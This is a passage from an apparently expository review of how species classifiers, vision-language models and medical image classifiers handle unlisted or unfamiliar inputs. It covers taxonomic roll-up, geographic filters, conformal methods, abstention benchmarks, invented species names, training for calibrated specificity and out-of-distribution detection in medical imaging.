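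*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that SpeciesNet names a species 83% of the time and that 94.5% of those names are correct. About 78% of animals therefore get the right species name and 5% get a wrong one. The other 17% get a broader answer or none, and Birch and Morris do not report how often the broader answers are right.

Neither study reports separate results for species left out of training. The usual remedy for SpeciesNet is to add the missing species. For example, the Wildlife Observatory of Australia has trained a version that recognises the musky rat-kangaroo and the orange-footed scrubfowl, which are not among the original 2,498 labels. As of June 2026, Google listed nine such adaptations, ranging from one with 13 taxa in Hawaii to one with 212 categories in Victoria.

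### When one species gets all the probability

Roll-up applies when a classifier divides probability among species. The Jersey tiger in the first section scored 97.6% as a scarlet tiger, so a program with a 65% threshold would accept that name at once and never add up the scores for a genus or family.

What happens to an unlisted species therefore depends on which listed species it resembles:

| The unlisted species resembles | Example scores | Answer with a 65% threshold |
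|---|---|---|
| two listed species of its own genus | 40% and 30% | the correct genus |
| two listed species of another genus | 40% and 30% | a wrong genus |
| four listed species from different families | 25% each | an order or class, which may be correct |
| one listed species | 97% | a wrong species |

The case in the second row can be common. In northeastern North America, a quarter of Open-Insect's local unlisted species share no genus with a listed species. Any listed genus would be wrong for these species, and the best correct answer is a family or a higher group.

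If a genus has only one listed species and no label of its own, roll-up can't stop at the genus. The genus gets the same score as the species, so a threshold that rejects one rejects the other. The program must either name the species or go straight to the family. Taxonomists did stop at the genus when they recorded the Galapagos squat lobster only as *Janetogalathea*.

A high total at a higher rank can also be meaningless. All three moths in the first section's classifier belong to the family Erebidae, so that family gets 100% for any photograph, even one of a beetle or a teacup. If the threshold is raised to 99%, the classifier would correctly answer "Erebidae" for the Jersey tiger, but it would give the same answer for the beetle and the teacup. SpeciesNet's "animal" answer is safer in this respect because it can come from a separate detector.

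Users notice confident mistakes even when a classifier can name a common ancestor instead. One person commenting on iNaturalist's update informally estimated that an old model's suggestions of certain fly species, including *Drosophila melanogaster*, were wrong more than nine times out of ten. The commenter proposed tracking how often other users correct each suggested species, and making the next model more likely to give a higher rank for species with many corrections. These corrections would add information missing from the model's probabilities, since they come from people who can recognise unlisted species.

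### Geographic filters

A classifier can rule out some confident mistakes by checking where the photograph was taken. Wildlife Insights introduced a country filter in the same 2020 update as roll-up, so that its model would no longer label a picture of an elephant from Asia "African elephant". Wildlife Insights reported that the filter removed at least 15% of the model's errors on average.

If the most probable species is not allowed in the region, SpeciesNet rolls the label up to a broader group that is allowed there. This can catch an unlisted species that roll-up based on scores alone would miss. For example, if an unlisted Australian mammal scores 97% as a large-antlered muntjac and the country is set to Australia, the filter blocks that name despite the high score and gives the animal a broader one. The filter has no effect if the listed species that the animal resembles also lives in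 Australia.

The same rule can make a correct identification vaguer. If a kangaroo escapes from an English zoo and the classifier recognises it with 97% confidence, a filter that allows no marsupials in the United Kingdom would reduce the answer to "mammal". Sharma and Zhao recommend the filter for work in a defined region, but they warn that it can suppress correct names for escaped or introduced animals and suggest switching it off for them. A biosecurity team can't always predict such cases. SpeciesNet's output includes the classifier's top five labels from before the filter, so a team that keeps the full file can search it for high-confidence names that the filter blocked.

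Some systems remove species that don't occur locally instead of rolling up to a higher rank. By default, iNaturalist leaves out taxa not found nearby, and TropiCam-AI lets users deselect those that don't occur in their study area. This prevents many confusions between listed species, but it could cause more errors with unlisted ones. Suppose an unlisted animal scores 90% for a foreign species, 8% for one local species and 2% for another. If a program deletes the foreign species and rescales the rest to total 100%, the first local species rises from 8% to 80% and passes a 65% threshold.

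### Placing an unlisted species in a group

A method designed for unlisted species has to include "in this genus, but none of its listed species" as a possible answer. PROTAX does this for DNA by adding a branch for unlisted taxa at each rank. Badirli and colleagues' Bayesian model uses a photograph and a DNA barcode to place insects from undescribed species in a genus. The barcode can help when the photograph is misleading, since two moths that look alike may still have clearly different DNA.

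*ProHOC* (2025) applies a similar idea to images alone. It combines networks trained at several depths of a class tree and places an image from an unlisted class at an inner node, the equivalent of a genus or family. Its measure is much stricter than TropiCam-AI's because a placement counts as correct only if it is at exactly the right node. For example, "mammal" would be wrong for an unlisted deer if "deer" were available.

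The method comes in two versions, and the table shows their accuracy on three image collections, one of them photographs of aircraft.

| Collection | Version | Listed classes | Unlisted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 67.8% | 19.2% |
| First | B | 62.5% | 30.3% |
| Second | A | 66.1% | 18.0% |
| Second | B | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| Aircraft | A | 80.1% | 17.1% |
| Aircraft | B | 78.0% | 22.7% |

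Version B, which also uses entropy, placed more unlisted images correctly in every collection but got fewer listed ones right. It still put about two-thirds or more of the unlisted images at the wrong node, though many of these mistakes were small. On average, the chosen node was 1.1 to 1.5 steps in the tree from the right one, counting correct answers as zero.

Images that belonged nowhere in the tree were easier to handle. When the aircraft system was also allowed to reject an image at the root, it correctly rejected between 78.2% and 94.4% of the images from three unrelated collections. Adding this option lowered its average accuracy on listed and unlisted aircraft from 50.3% to 47.1%.

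### A chosen accuracy and its price

Roll-up can reach any accuracy on listed species if the answers are vague enough, since "animal" is always right for an animal. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, therefore measure how specific the answers are as well as how often they are correct. For a group that contains m of the n listed species,

specificity = 1 − log(m) / log(n)

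Goren and colleagues use a measure called hierarchical coverage to score how specific an answer is. If the list has 1,000 species, a species name scores 1, a genus with 10 listed species scores 0.67, a family with 100 scores 0.33, and an answer that covers the whole list scores 0.

Their main method adjusts the probabilities by temperature scaling, then starts at the most probable species and climbs until a group reaches the threshold, as in the deer example. An alternative is to search the whole tree for the most specific group above the threshold, but raising the threshold can then turn a right answer into a wrong one. Suppose one species has a probability of 40% and three species in another genus have 20% each. The program names the first species at a threshold of 35%, but at 55% it switches to the other genus, which totals 60%. That answer is wrong if the first species is correct. Climbing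 avoids this problem because it only considers groups that contain the first species.

Goren and colleagues set the threshold in a way that resembles conformal prediction:

1. For each of a set of labelled photographs, find the lowest threshold at which the answer would be correct. If the species name is already right, this is zero. If the animal in the deer example is a sika, it is just above 40%, where "red deer" becomes *Cervus*.
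2. Sort these values. With 99 photographs and a target accuracy of 95%, take the 95th smallest as the threshold.

An answer counts as accurate if it names the correct species or a group that contains it. If the new photographs are exchangeable with the labelled ones, accuracy will be close to the target, within a margin that the developer can calculate for a chosen confidence level.

The researchers tested this on 1,115 classifiers trained on the 1,000 ImageNet categories, using 5,000 labelled images to set each threshold. For targets of 90% and above, average accuracy was within 0.02 percentage points of the target. The last column gives the number of categories that a single group with that average specificity would contain.

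| Target accuracy | Average specificity | Equivalent group size |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.87 | 2–3 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 5 |
| 99% | 0.40 | 63 |
| 99.5% | 0.26 | 166 |

Raising accuracy from 95% to 99% means giving up far more detail than raising it from 90% to 95%. Still, partial answers are better than refusals. For six classifiers trained on iNaturalist photographs, naming a higher rank when uncertain reduced the error, averaged over all levels of specificity, by 24% compared with refusing every uncertain image. The alternative rule reduced it by 10%.

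Conformal methods can also return one or more groups, with a guarantee that they contain the correct listed species at a chosen rate. A single group may have to be very broad when the species that look alike are not closely related. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil from a collection of 1,000 European plants. When limited to one group, the method returned all 1,000 species. When allowed up to three, it returned trefoil, wild tulip and lesser celandine, each as a single species. All three have yellow flowers but belong to different families, so any group that includes them all is very large.

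den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, allow a mixture of species and higher groups and choose the combination by balancing the number of names against the number of species they cover. The table compares the two studies' results:

| Data and target | Form of the answer | Average number of listed classes covered |
|---|---|---|
| Plants, 90% (Mortier and colleagues) | List of species | 44 |
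| Plants, 90% | Up to three groups or species | 390 |
| Plants, 90% | One group or species | 521 |
| ImageNet, 98% (den Hengst and colleagues) | List of classes | 11 |
| ImageNet, 98% | Mixture, 3.7 names on average | 86 |
| ImageNet, 98% | One group or class | 345 |

The groups were huge partly because the plant classifier's best guess was right only 42% of the time. On Caltech-101, a collection of everyday objects and animals, the classifier was 90% accurate, and a single group covered an average of 4.4 of the 97 classes. A shorter answer can still be easier to use. In 500 random examples, den Hengst and colleagues preferred the mixtures to plain lists for 71% of the ImageNet images, although they were judging their own method and could tell which answer it had produced.

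These guarantees all assume that the correct species is on the list. Higher ranks offer a way to extend them, because "Erebidae" is a correct answer for a Jersey tiger even if its species name is missing. A developer could include unlisted species in the photographs used to set the climbing threshold, and count an answer as correct if it names a group containing the species. The guarantee would then cover unlisted species too, as long as they were as common and as hard to recognise in use as in those photographs.

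A threshold high enough to handle unlisted species could also leave many listed animals without a species name. Suppose 10% of the photographs show unlisted species, and the program gives each of these a score of at least 97% for some listed species. To reach 95% accuracy, it has to name a correct higher group for at least half of them, so the threshold must be at least 97%. Every listed animal that scores below the threshold would then lose its species name too.

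## Vision-language models that may answer "unknown"

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in words. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use models of this kind. Such a model has no fixed list of species, so a user can photograph a moth, ask what it is, and invite the answer "unknown". The model can also give a vaguer name, such as "a tiger moth", without the table of species and groups that roll-up needs.

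The model writes its answer one word fragment at a time. At each step it calculates a logit for every fragment in a large vocabulary, applies softmax, picks one fragment and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole name is the product of the probabilities at each step. If a model gives the genus *Arctia* 80% and then gives *caja* 50%, the full name of the garden tiger moth has a probability of 40%.

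A vision-language model chooses between "unknown" and a species name in the same way it chooses among the names. The probability of "unknown" depends on the photograph, the wording of the question and how often training rewarded such answers. Because the model isn't limited to a fixed list, it can also combine a real genus with a second word that no species in that genus has. A closed-set classifier can't invent a name like this, although it can still choose the wrong one from its list.

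It is also hard to tell which species count as unlisted for these models. Developers rarely publish the vast collections of text and images they train them on, so researchers usually have to guess which species a model has seen.

### Insects at a light trap

*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle unfamiliar insects, using two sets of photographs. The "known" set has 200 photographs of 100 species from iNaturalist. The "novel" set has 237 photographs of 100 species, which a field team took in Central and South America, mostly of insects attracted to a light. "Novel" means that a model had probably seen few or no labelled photographs of the species. Some of these species already have scientific names.

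The instructions told each model to give the order, family, genus and species, and to write "Unknown" at any rank where it was not confident. For a novel insect, a model generally got credit for leaving the species unknown. For a known insect, it got credit for any species name, right or wrong.

The table shows the results for all 12 models, in percent. If "Unknown" counts as a flag, the fourth column is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

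| Model | Credit on novel insects | Credit on known insects | Difference between the rates | Species F1 on known insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 55.27 | 61.00 | 16.3 | 0.00 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.93 | 47.00 | 14.9 | 1.01 |
| o3 | 80.17 | 31.50 | 11.7 | 1.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.11 | 31.50 | 6.6 | 0.45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 81.43 | 24.50 | 5.9 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.65 | 40.00 | −1.4 | 3.00 |
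| GPT-4o | 77.64 | 16.50 | −5.9 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 75.11 | 19.00 | −5.9 | 1.47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.76 | 5.00 | −7.2 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2-VL | 75.53 | 16.00 | −8.5 | 0.52 |
| Grok-2-Vision | 87.76 | 1.00 | −11.2 | 0.99 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.76 | 0.00 | −12.2 | 0.00 |

Claude 3 Opus tied with two other models for the best score on novel insects, 87.76% (208 of the 237 photographs), but it did not name a species for any of the 200 known ones. A program that always printed "Unknown" would probably have done just as well on both sets. Twelve of the novel species have species labels in the dataset, and their photographs may account for the other 29, since "Unknown" would not count as correct for them. If so, 87.76% is the score for never naming a species, and the differences in the fourth column are too low for models that abstained often.

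The score on known insects is misleading too. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of them, but its species F1 was zero, so practically none of those 122 names were right. "Unknown" would have been a better answer for nearly all of those insects, yet would have lowered the score. A user choosing a model needs the numbers of right names, wrong names and abstentions in each set.

The models did better at higher ranks, but much worse on novel insects than on known ones. On known insects, GPT-4.1 and o3 both reached an F1 of 100% for the order and 44% for the family. On novel insects, the best F1 of any model was 53% for the order and 17% for the family. So even when a model correctly withheld the species, the family it gave was unreliable.

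Chiranjeevi and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers, and an entomologist reviewed the explanations for about 20 photographs. One model identified a moth as *Rivula propinqualis*, citing its straw-yellow colour, resting posture and faint wing stripes. The entomologist pointed out that many unrelated genera share these features, that the wing spots did not match, and that *R. propinqualis* lives more than 1,000 kilometres further north. The moth may belong to an undescribed species. In other cases, models cited a coiled tongue or hearing organs that the photograph did not show.

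### Birds that a photograph cannot identify

A model may know a species well and still be unable to identify it from a particular photograph. Taxonomists use the sign indet. for such cases. Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues (2026), in *RealBirdID*, collected photographs of this kind by using the discussions that iNaturalist users have about difficult birds:

1. They started with 1.4 million bird observations and kept the first photograph of each.
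2. Software removed photographs with no visible bird or very poor quality, which left 410,000.
3. They kept observations that the community had identified only to genus or a higher rank.
4. A program searched the comments for reasons, such as a hidden wing or the need to hear the bird's call.
5. An expert checked some of the results using a field guide, and the team used the corrections to improve the search.

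The final set has 3,253 "unanswerable" photographs. They are unanswerable mainly because of poor image quality, a bad angle or hidden body parts, or the need for a sound recording. For comparison, the researchers added 31,885 "answerable" photographs of 3,442 species from the same genera.

They then tested whether models gave their top species a lower probability on unanswerable photographs than on answerable ones. On a measure similar to AUROC, where guessing scores 50%, the models scored between 39.2% and 53.2%, so their confidence was almost useless for deciding when to abstain.

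The choice of photographs may explain part of this result. The unanswerable set contains many crows, gulls and kingbirds, while the answerable set covers thousands of species from around the world. All 16 models named the genus correctly more often for the unanswerable photographs. A model could therefore be more confident about a crow that nobody can identify to species than about a clear picture of a rare bird.

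Even an "answerable" photograph can be answered only by someone who knows the species. GPT-5 named the species correctly for 10.4% of these photographs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 12.7%, both with reasoning set to its minimum. BioCLIP, a much smaller model trained on organisms, reached 17.0%. Since most names were wrong, abstaining would often have been the right choice on this set too.

Lawrence and colleagues also counted how often four open-weight (downloadable) models declined in words to name a species on the unanswerable set. They worded each instruction in 15 equivalent ways. InternVL3's abstention rate typically ranged from 3% to 23% depending on the wording. Telling Qwen2.5-VL to refuse if unsure raised its average rate from 15% to 67%, but also made the rate vary more between wordings. Gemma 3 stayed at about 1% to 2% whatever the instruction. These rates cover only unanswerable photographs,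 so the rise for Qwen2.5-VL does not show that it became better at distinguishing them from answerable ones.

When the models did abstain, they often gave the wrong reason. Qwen2.5-VL attributed 42.4% of the abstentions whose real cause was the angle or a hidden body part to image quality. The models almost never identified when a sound recording was needed. The reason matters to the user because a sharper photograph will not help separate two birds that differ only in their calls.

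### Names that do not exist

Researchers often leave camera traps in places without reliable internet, where only a small model can run on the device. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four such models on 96 species, using clear iNaturalist photographs and camera-trap images, and gave the models all 96 names to choose from. BioCLIP has 300 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the vision-language models' 2 to 8 billion.

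| Model | Correct on iNaturalist photographs | Correct on camera-trap images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% |
| BioCLIP, cropped images | 89.0% | 71.0% |

Every model was less accurate on the camera-trap images, which showed the same species (a covariate shift). BioCLIP's accuracy fell by 18 points, about as much as the best vision-language model's. Accuracy also fell at genus and family level, which suggests that blur, darkness and partly hidden animals caused much of the loss.

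Zhou and colleagues then removed the list, asked for a scientific name, and checked the answers against the Global Biodiversity Information Facility's taxonomy. They report that 5.9% to 9.6% of the answers were names of species that do not exist. The 9.6% consists of 6.3% with a real genus but an invalid species and 3.3% with an invented genus. Another 90.0% were real species but the wrong ones. Because these figures add up to nearly 100%, they are probably percentages of the wrong answers only, and invented names would then make up a smaller share of all answers. Gemma 3 invented names three to eight times as often as any of the Qwen models.

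A program that looks up names in a taxonomic database can catch invented ones, but it would miss nine out of ten of these mistakes because the names belong to real species.

Zhou and colleagues recommend giving the model a list of candidate species, which prevents most invented names. But the closed-set problem returns if the animal's species is not on the list. A safer prompt would include the local species and an "unknown" option, though they did not test such a prompt on unlisted species.

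A model may also fail to answer for reasons other than caution. On camera-trap images, Qwen3-VL 2B failed to give a usable answer to 48.7% of the questions with a list, compared with 1.2% to 3.0% for the two larger Qwen models. Counting these failures as abstentions would make the weakest of the three models appear the most cautious.

### Recognising a name and recalling it

A model that can pick the right name from a list may still be unable to produce it. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Bio-VQA, a large collection of questions about photographs of organisms. The study tested 18 open-weight models, including versions of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4. The models averaged 3.9% when they had to write an organism's common name and 64.5% when they could choose from four names for the same photographs.

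Guessing among four names would give 25%, so the models recognised many names that they could not recall. The wrong options came at random from the same taxonomic class, so a bird would usually appear with three unrelated birds. Choosing among four close relatives would probably be harder. A multiple-choice test can therefore greatly overstate how well a model will answer an open question.

Bio-VQA also asks for the name at different ranks:

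| Rank | Average accuracy of the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% |
| Class | 54.5% |
| Order | 54.1% |
| Family | 38.2% |
| Genus | 24.7% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% |

The models would have made fewer mistakes by stopping at a higher rank, but they got even the phylum wrong more than a quarter of the time. Half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would score 50%. Larger models were more accurate, mainly at the higher ranks. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 38-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3, accuracy rose by 18.7 percentage points for the class and 6.5 for the scientific name.

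The best vision-language model gave the right scientific name for 26.9% of the photographs, compared with 54.4% for BioCLIP-2. BioCLIP-2 had an advantage because it chooses from a fixed list and was trained on the collection that supplied these photographs.

Newer models have superseded all the commercial models in these species tests. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, whereas the strongest public models in December 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Current models may therefore make fewer errors than these studies report. The flaws in the scoring do not depend on the model, so a newer model could still score highly on novel insects by abstaining on everything.

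### Giving the model reference photographs

A vision-language model can compare a puzzling specimen with named ones, much as a taxonomist does. In *DeepTaxon* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a search program first picks the 16 species that look most like the new photograph from the 10,000 species in a reference library. The model then receives four photographs of each, compares them with the new one in writing, and either chooses a species or answers "discovery".

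The model was trained to choose the right species if it was among the candidates and to answer "discovery" otherwise. This rule provides many difficult examples without extra labelling. But "discovery" is also the correct answer when the species is in the library and the search failed to find it, so the answer is only weak evidence that the library lacks the species.

The system named 60.1% of listed species correctly. The table compares how often it answered "discovery" for things absent from the library with the results of a softmax threshold that lowered an image classifier's accuracy by at most 5%.

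| Photographs | DeepTaxon | Softmax threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 99.9% | 92.9% |
| Cars | 99.8% | 77.0% |
| Food | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Flowers | 49.4% | 26.2% |
| Dog breeds | 42.9% | 33.1% |
| Butterflies | 15.6% | 9.2% |

The system almost always classified aircraft as unlisted, but it gave a listed name to about five out of six unlisted butterflies. So close relatives were the hardest case here too, even though the model could see reference photographs and explain its comparison. The results don't include a false positive rate, because the 60.1% figure combines wrong names and false "discoveries" into one error rate.

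### Scores that reward guessing

Language models have the same problem with written questions. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can then raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that knows 60 of 100 answers gets 60 points if it abstains on the other 40. If it guesses on those instead, with a 10% chance of being right on each, it gets 64 on average.

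A penalty for wrong answers changes this, as Chow's rule implies. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and guessing on all 40 questions would lower its score from 60 to 28. With a penalty of 19 points, the threshold rises to 95%.

Developers use such scores to compare and train models. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, cite the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that common training and testing methods encourage models to answer when they don't know enough. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, make the same criticism of tests on scientific claims. Their system splits a claim into conditions, checks each one against sentences from scientific papers, and withholds a verdict if the evidence does not clearly support or contradict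 any of the essential conditions. Across six language models, accuracy varied little when the system had to answer everything, but withholding the least certain answers greatly reduced the error rate.

*AbstentionBench* (2025) tests abstention directly, with about 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. Some questions have no answer, and others are too vague or rest on outdated information. Lawrence and colleagues report that it showed larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

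### When a family name prompts a guess

Many language models search for documents before they answer, and a document may contain only part of the answer. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which disease the drug lovastatin treats. The expected answer is familial hyperlipidemia, but the document mentions only hyperlipidemia, the broader family of diseases. A careful model would give the broader name, abstain or search further.

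Three language models answered multiple-choice questions that included the option "Not enough information to tell". They chose this option less often when the document they were given named the family of diseases than when it named neither the disease nor its family. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate fell from 83.8% to 55.3%. The average difference across the three models was 13.8 percentage points after adjusting for how they answered without a document. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

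The two groups of questions tested different facts, so the researchers also edited documents that contained the answer. In one version they replaced the name of the disease with the name of its family, and in the other they deleted every sentence that mentioned the disease. The models abstained 17.4 points less often when they saw the family name than when the sentences were missing. An explicit instruction to abstain when the document gave only a broad category did not solve the problem.

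The effect also appeared in 900 questions about which species eat, hunt, parasitise or pollinate one another, where a document might give only the genus. If a taxonomist records a shrimp as "Penaeoidea fam. indet.", the group name might therefore lead a model to supply a species that the taxonomist deliberately left out.

Looking up the members of the broader group could help. In the drug questions, a list of the diseases in the right family contained a correct answer 98.5% of the time. But the best complete system, which had to find the right family in the document and then choose from the list, recovered a correct disease in only 26.8% of cases.

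### Teaching a model to answer less precisely

Letting a model answer vaguely is useful only if it stays specific about things it can identify. Angheben, Berasi and colleagues (2026), in *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification*, found that Qwen2.5-VL 7B gave a correct but very general answer for almost 75% of photographs of cars and aircraft. When they asked it 64 times about each photograph and kept the best answer, the results were much more specific, so the model could often give a more specific answer than its first one. But telling it to be specific produced more wrong names.

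The solution was to adjust the reward to what the model could manage. During training, the model answers several times for each photograph, and another language model grades the answers, with wrong answers lowest, followed by "I don't know", general answers and the exact name. An answer earns a reward if it reaches the level of the best one in the group. If the best answer for a golden-winged warbler is "warbler", that answer earns the reward, and training does not push the model to guess the species. After training only on birds, the model gave more specific answers about other subjects without making more errors.

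A single overall score can still favour vague answers. Angheben and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the share of answers that are not wrong and a specificity score. A system that answered "animal" for every animal would always be right and have a specificity of 0.5, for an overall score of 0.67. One that always abstained would score 0.40.

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the same idea to longer texts. The system splits a text into separate claims and asks the model how confident it is in each. For an uncertain claim, the model writes a series of less specific versions, and the system keeps the most specific one that passes a threshold. "Born on July 24, 1897" might become "born in July 1897" or "born in 1897". In tests with five language models, this balanced errors against lost information better than deleting uncertain claims did, by up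 to 35.61% on the study's main measure.

Ellinger and Groh instead trained models to choose the level of detail themselves. They asked a model each question 20 times and looked for the most precise answer that at least 16 of the replies supported. If the replies gave different days in 1879 for Albert Einstein's birth, the model learned to answer "1879". If the replies had too little in common, it learned to answer "I don't know".

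They scored a wrong answer as −1, an abstention as 0, and a correct answer by how much it narrowed down a period of 1,000 years:

score = log(1,000 / years remaining) / log(1,000 / (1/365))

An exact date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. A model that is certain of the year should therefore give the exact date only if it is at least 77% sure of it.

The table shows the average scores for dates of birth and death, multiplied by 100. The third column shows what the untrained model would have scored if a program had shortened any answer more precise than a fixed level, such as the year, to that level. The researchers chose the best level for each model after seeing the results.

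| Model | Before training | Best single level | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | −73.5 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | −23.8 | 15.0 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.0 | 29.3 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −2.6 | 29.9 | 15.5 |

All four models improved, but only Ministral and Qwen clearly did better than the simple rule. For Gemma, always giving just the year would have worked about twice as well as the training.

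Training also made Gemma abstain less on other kinds of questions, such as who wrote a book. Its accuracy rose from 25.4% to 36.2%, but the untrained version still did better in a comparison that ranked abstentions above wrong answers. In 916 of the 1,103 cases where the untrained version did better, it abstained and the trained version gave a wrong answer.

The method also relies on the model's answers varying when it is wrong. Ellinger and Groh note that a model can confidently repeat the same false answer. If it calls a Jersey tiger a scarlet tiger in all 20 replies, the training will teach it to keep giving that name.

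## Where rejection fails to transfer to medicine, security and other uses

Doctors have the same complaint about classifiers as taxonomists. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a study based partly on interviews, a radiologist remarks: "The software will never say that it doesn't know." A hospital could add a rejection score to its software, just as a moth project can. But species identification has five advantages that other uses may lack:

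- A new species usually matters more than a new camera.
- A genus or family name is still true and often useful.
- A specimen can wait for a DNA test or a specialist.
- Moths do not adapt to the classifier.
- Taxonomists have a rough idea of how many species are missing from the list.

### New diseases and new scanners

In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) tested 24 rejection scores on 14 sets of medical images. One of their three classifiers labels small crops from microscope slides as showing a dividing cell, a cell that resembles one, or neither. They trained it on slides of one cancer type, all from one scanner, then tried it on slides that differed in various ways. The table shows the AUROC for telling these slides from familiar ones.

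| Score | Same cancer, new scanners | New cancer, same scanner | New cancer, species and scanner | Unrelated cell images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance, all layers | 99.2% | 71.5% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 58.6% | 63.7% | 62.6% | 90.9% |
| Softmax | 53.4% | 60.2% | 54.1% | 80.9% |

The first score had the best average of all 24. It includes the network's early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours, and it detected a new scanner almost every time. It was much worse at detecting a new cancer when the scanner stayed the same. A hospital that relied on it would get many flags after buying a new scanner and could still miss many slides of an unfamiliar cancer. Gutbrod and colleagues call this score's results potentially misleading. Its setup also uses examples of unfamiliar images to weight each layer.

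The new cancer is not quite like an unlisted species, because the three labels still apply to its cells. Unlisted surgical instruments are a closer match. Another of the classifiers names the instruments in videos of gallbladder operations. Given images of robotic instruments from operations on pigs, it often labelled them "grasper", with an average softmax probability of 94%, compared with 79% for familiar images it gave the same label. Scores based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 34% on the robotic instruments, so they usually ranked these as less suspicious than the listed instruments.

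Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag images from a new scanner. An earlier benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, counts images of familiar classes as familiar even when conditions have changed, so a good system should accept and classify them. Gutbrod and colleagues want detectors to distinguish these images from familiar ones, because hospitals often have too little data to train a classifier that works on every scanner.

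Whether to reject an image should depend on whether the classifier still works on it. In the gallbladder videos, the all-layer score had an AUROC of 46% on frames with medium smoke, where the instrument was still clearly visible, and 84% on frames with heavy smoke, which obscured it. Someone who only wants the name of the instrument has little reason to reject the frames with medium smoke, so the 46% need not count as a failure.

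Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) tested this distinction in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main classifier decides whether a fetal ultrasound image shows the abdomen, brain, femur or thorax. They also trained networks to recognise the scanner, the image type or the mother's body mass index group. For each of the four tasks, they trained five networks with each of eight ways of measuring uncertainty, 160 networks in total.

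The main classifier became less accurate on images from another site, and less accurate still on images from African clinics with simpler scanners. The networks trained to recognise scanners were the best at detecting both changes. Wong and colleagues then used each network's uncertainty to decide which images the main classifier should skip. The remaining answers were generally more accurate when they used the main classifier's own uncertainty. Whether a scanner is familiar does not determine how hard its images are to classify. Wong and colleagues recommend using networks trained to recognise scanners to decide when to retrain a system, and the main classifier's uncertainty to decide which patients' images to refer to a clinician.

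A detector can also react to something with no medical meaning, such as pen marks on the skin. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods on seven benchmarks, including one with a classifier that separates malignant from benign skin lesions. The Mahalanobis distance had a 31.5% higher AUROC for images with red ink than for images with black ink, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

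Anthony and colleagues found the same effect when they recoloured colour charts in the photographs, which rules out other differences between the images as the cause. They suggest that unusual colours mainly shift the features along directions that already vary a lot in the training images. The Mahalanobis distance gives such directions little weight. Removing them reduced the effect for several methods.

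A change in disease can reduce a classifier's accuracy far more than a change in patients' appearance. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, studied a network trained on eight types of skin growth, mostly in light-skinned patients. They froze its features and trained a new final layer for each test. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the classes, was 0.62 on familiar diseases. It was 0.21 on a collection dominated by conditions such as eczema and infections, grouped into seven categories, where guessing would give 0.14. Among patients with similar diseases, the gap between the best and worst skin-tone groups was 0.14. The worst group was not always the darkest across the four networks tested.

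The new final layer was trained on labelled examples of the unfamiliar diseases, so missing labels can't explain the failure. The network had not learned the features that distinguish those diseases. A network trained on a wider range of skin diseases reached 0.41 with only ten labelled examples per category. The comparison with skin tone is rough, because Kunwor and colleagues measured tone on a two-class task with only 55 to 77 test images per group.

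Detection works best when the input is very different from the training data. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* proposes a method that, in its 2025 evaluation, detected very different medical images perfectly and had an AUROC of 90.2% on more similar ones. In the tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, five of the 24 scores perfectly separated brain scans from scans of hearts and abdomens.

Even images that differ greatly from the training data may not be rejected. For the surgical-instrument classifier, the unrelated images showed bowel polyps and eye operations, and 18 of the 24 scores had an average AUROC below 50%. The classifier confidently labelled many of the polyp pictures "no instrument", which was usually right because only ten of the 1,000 contain one. Counting that answer as a failure makes sense if the aim is to find images from the wrong operation, but not if the aim is to avoid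 wrong answers.

### When a broader diagnosis is useful

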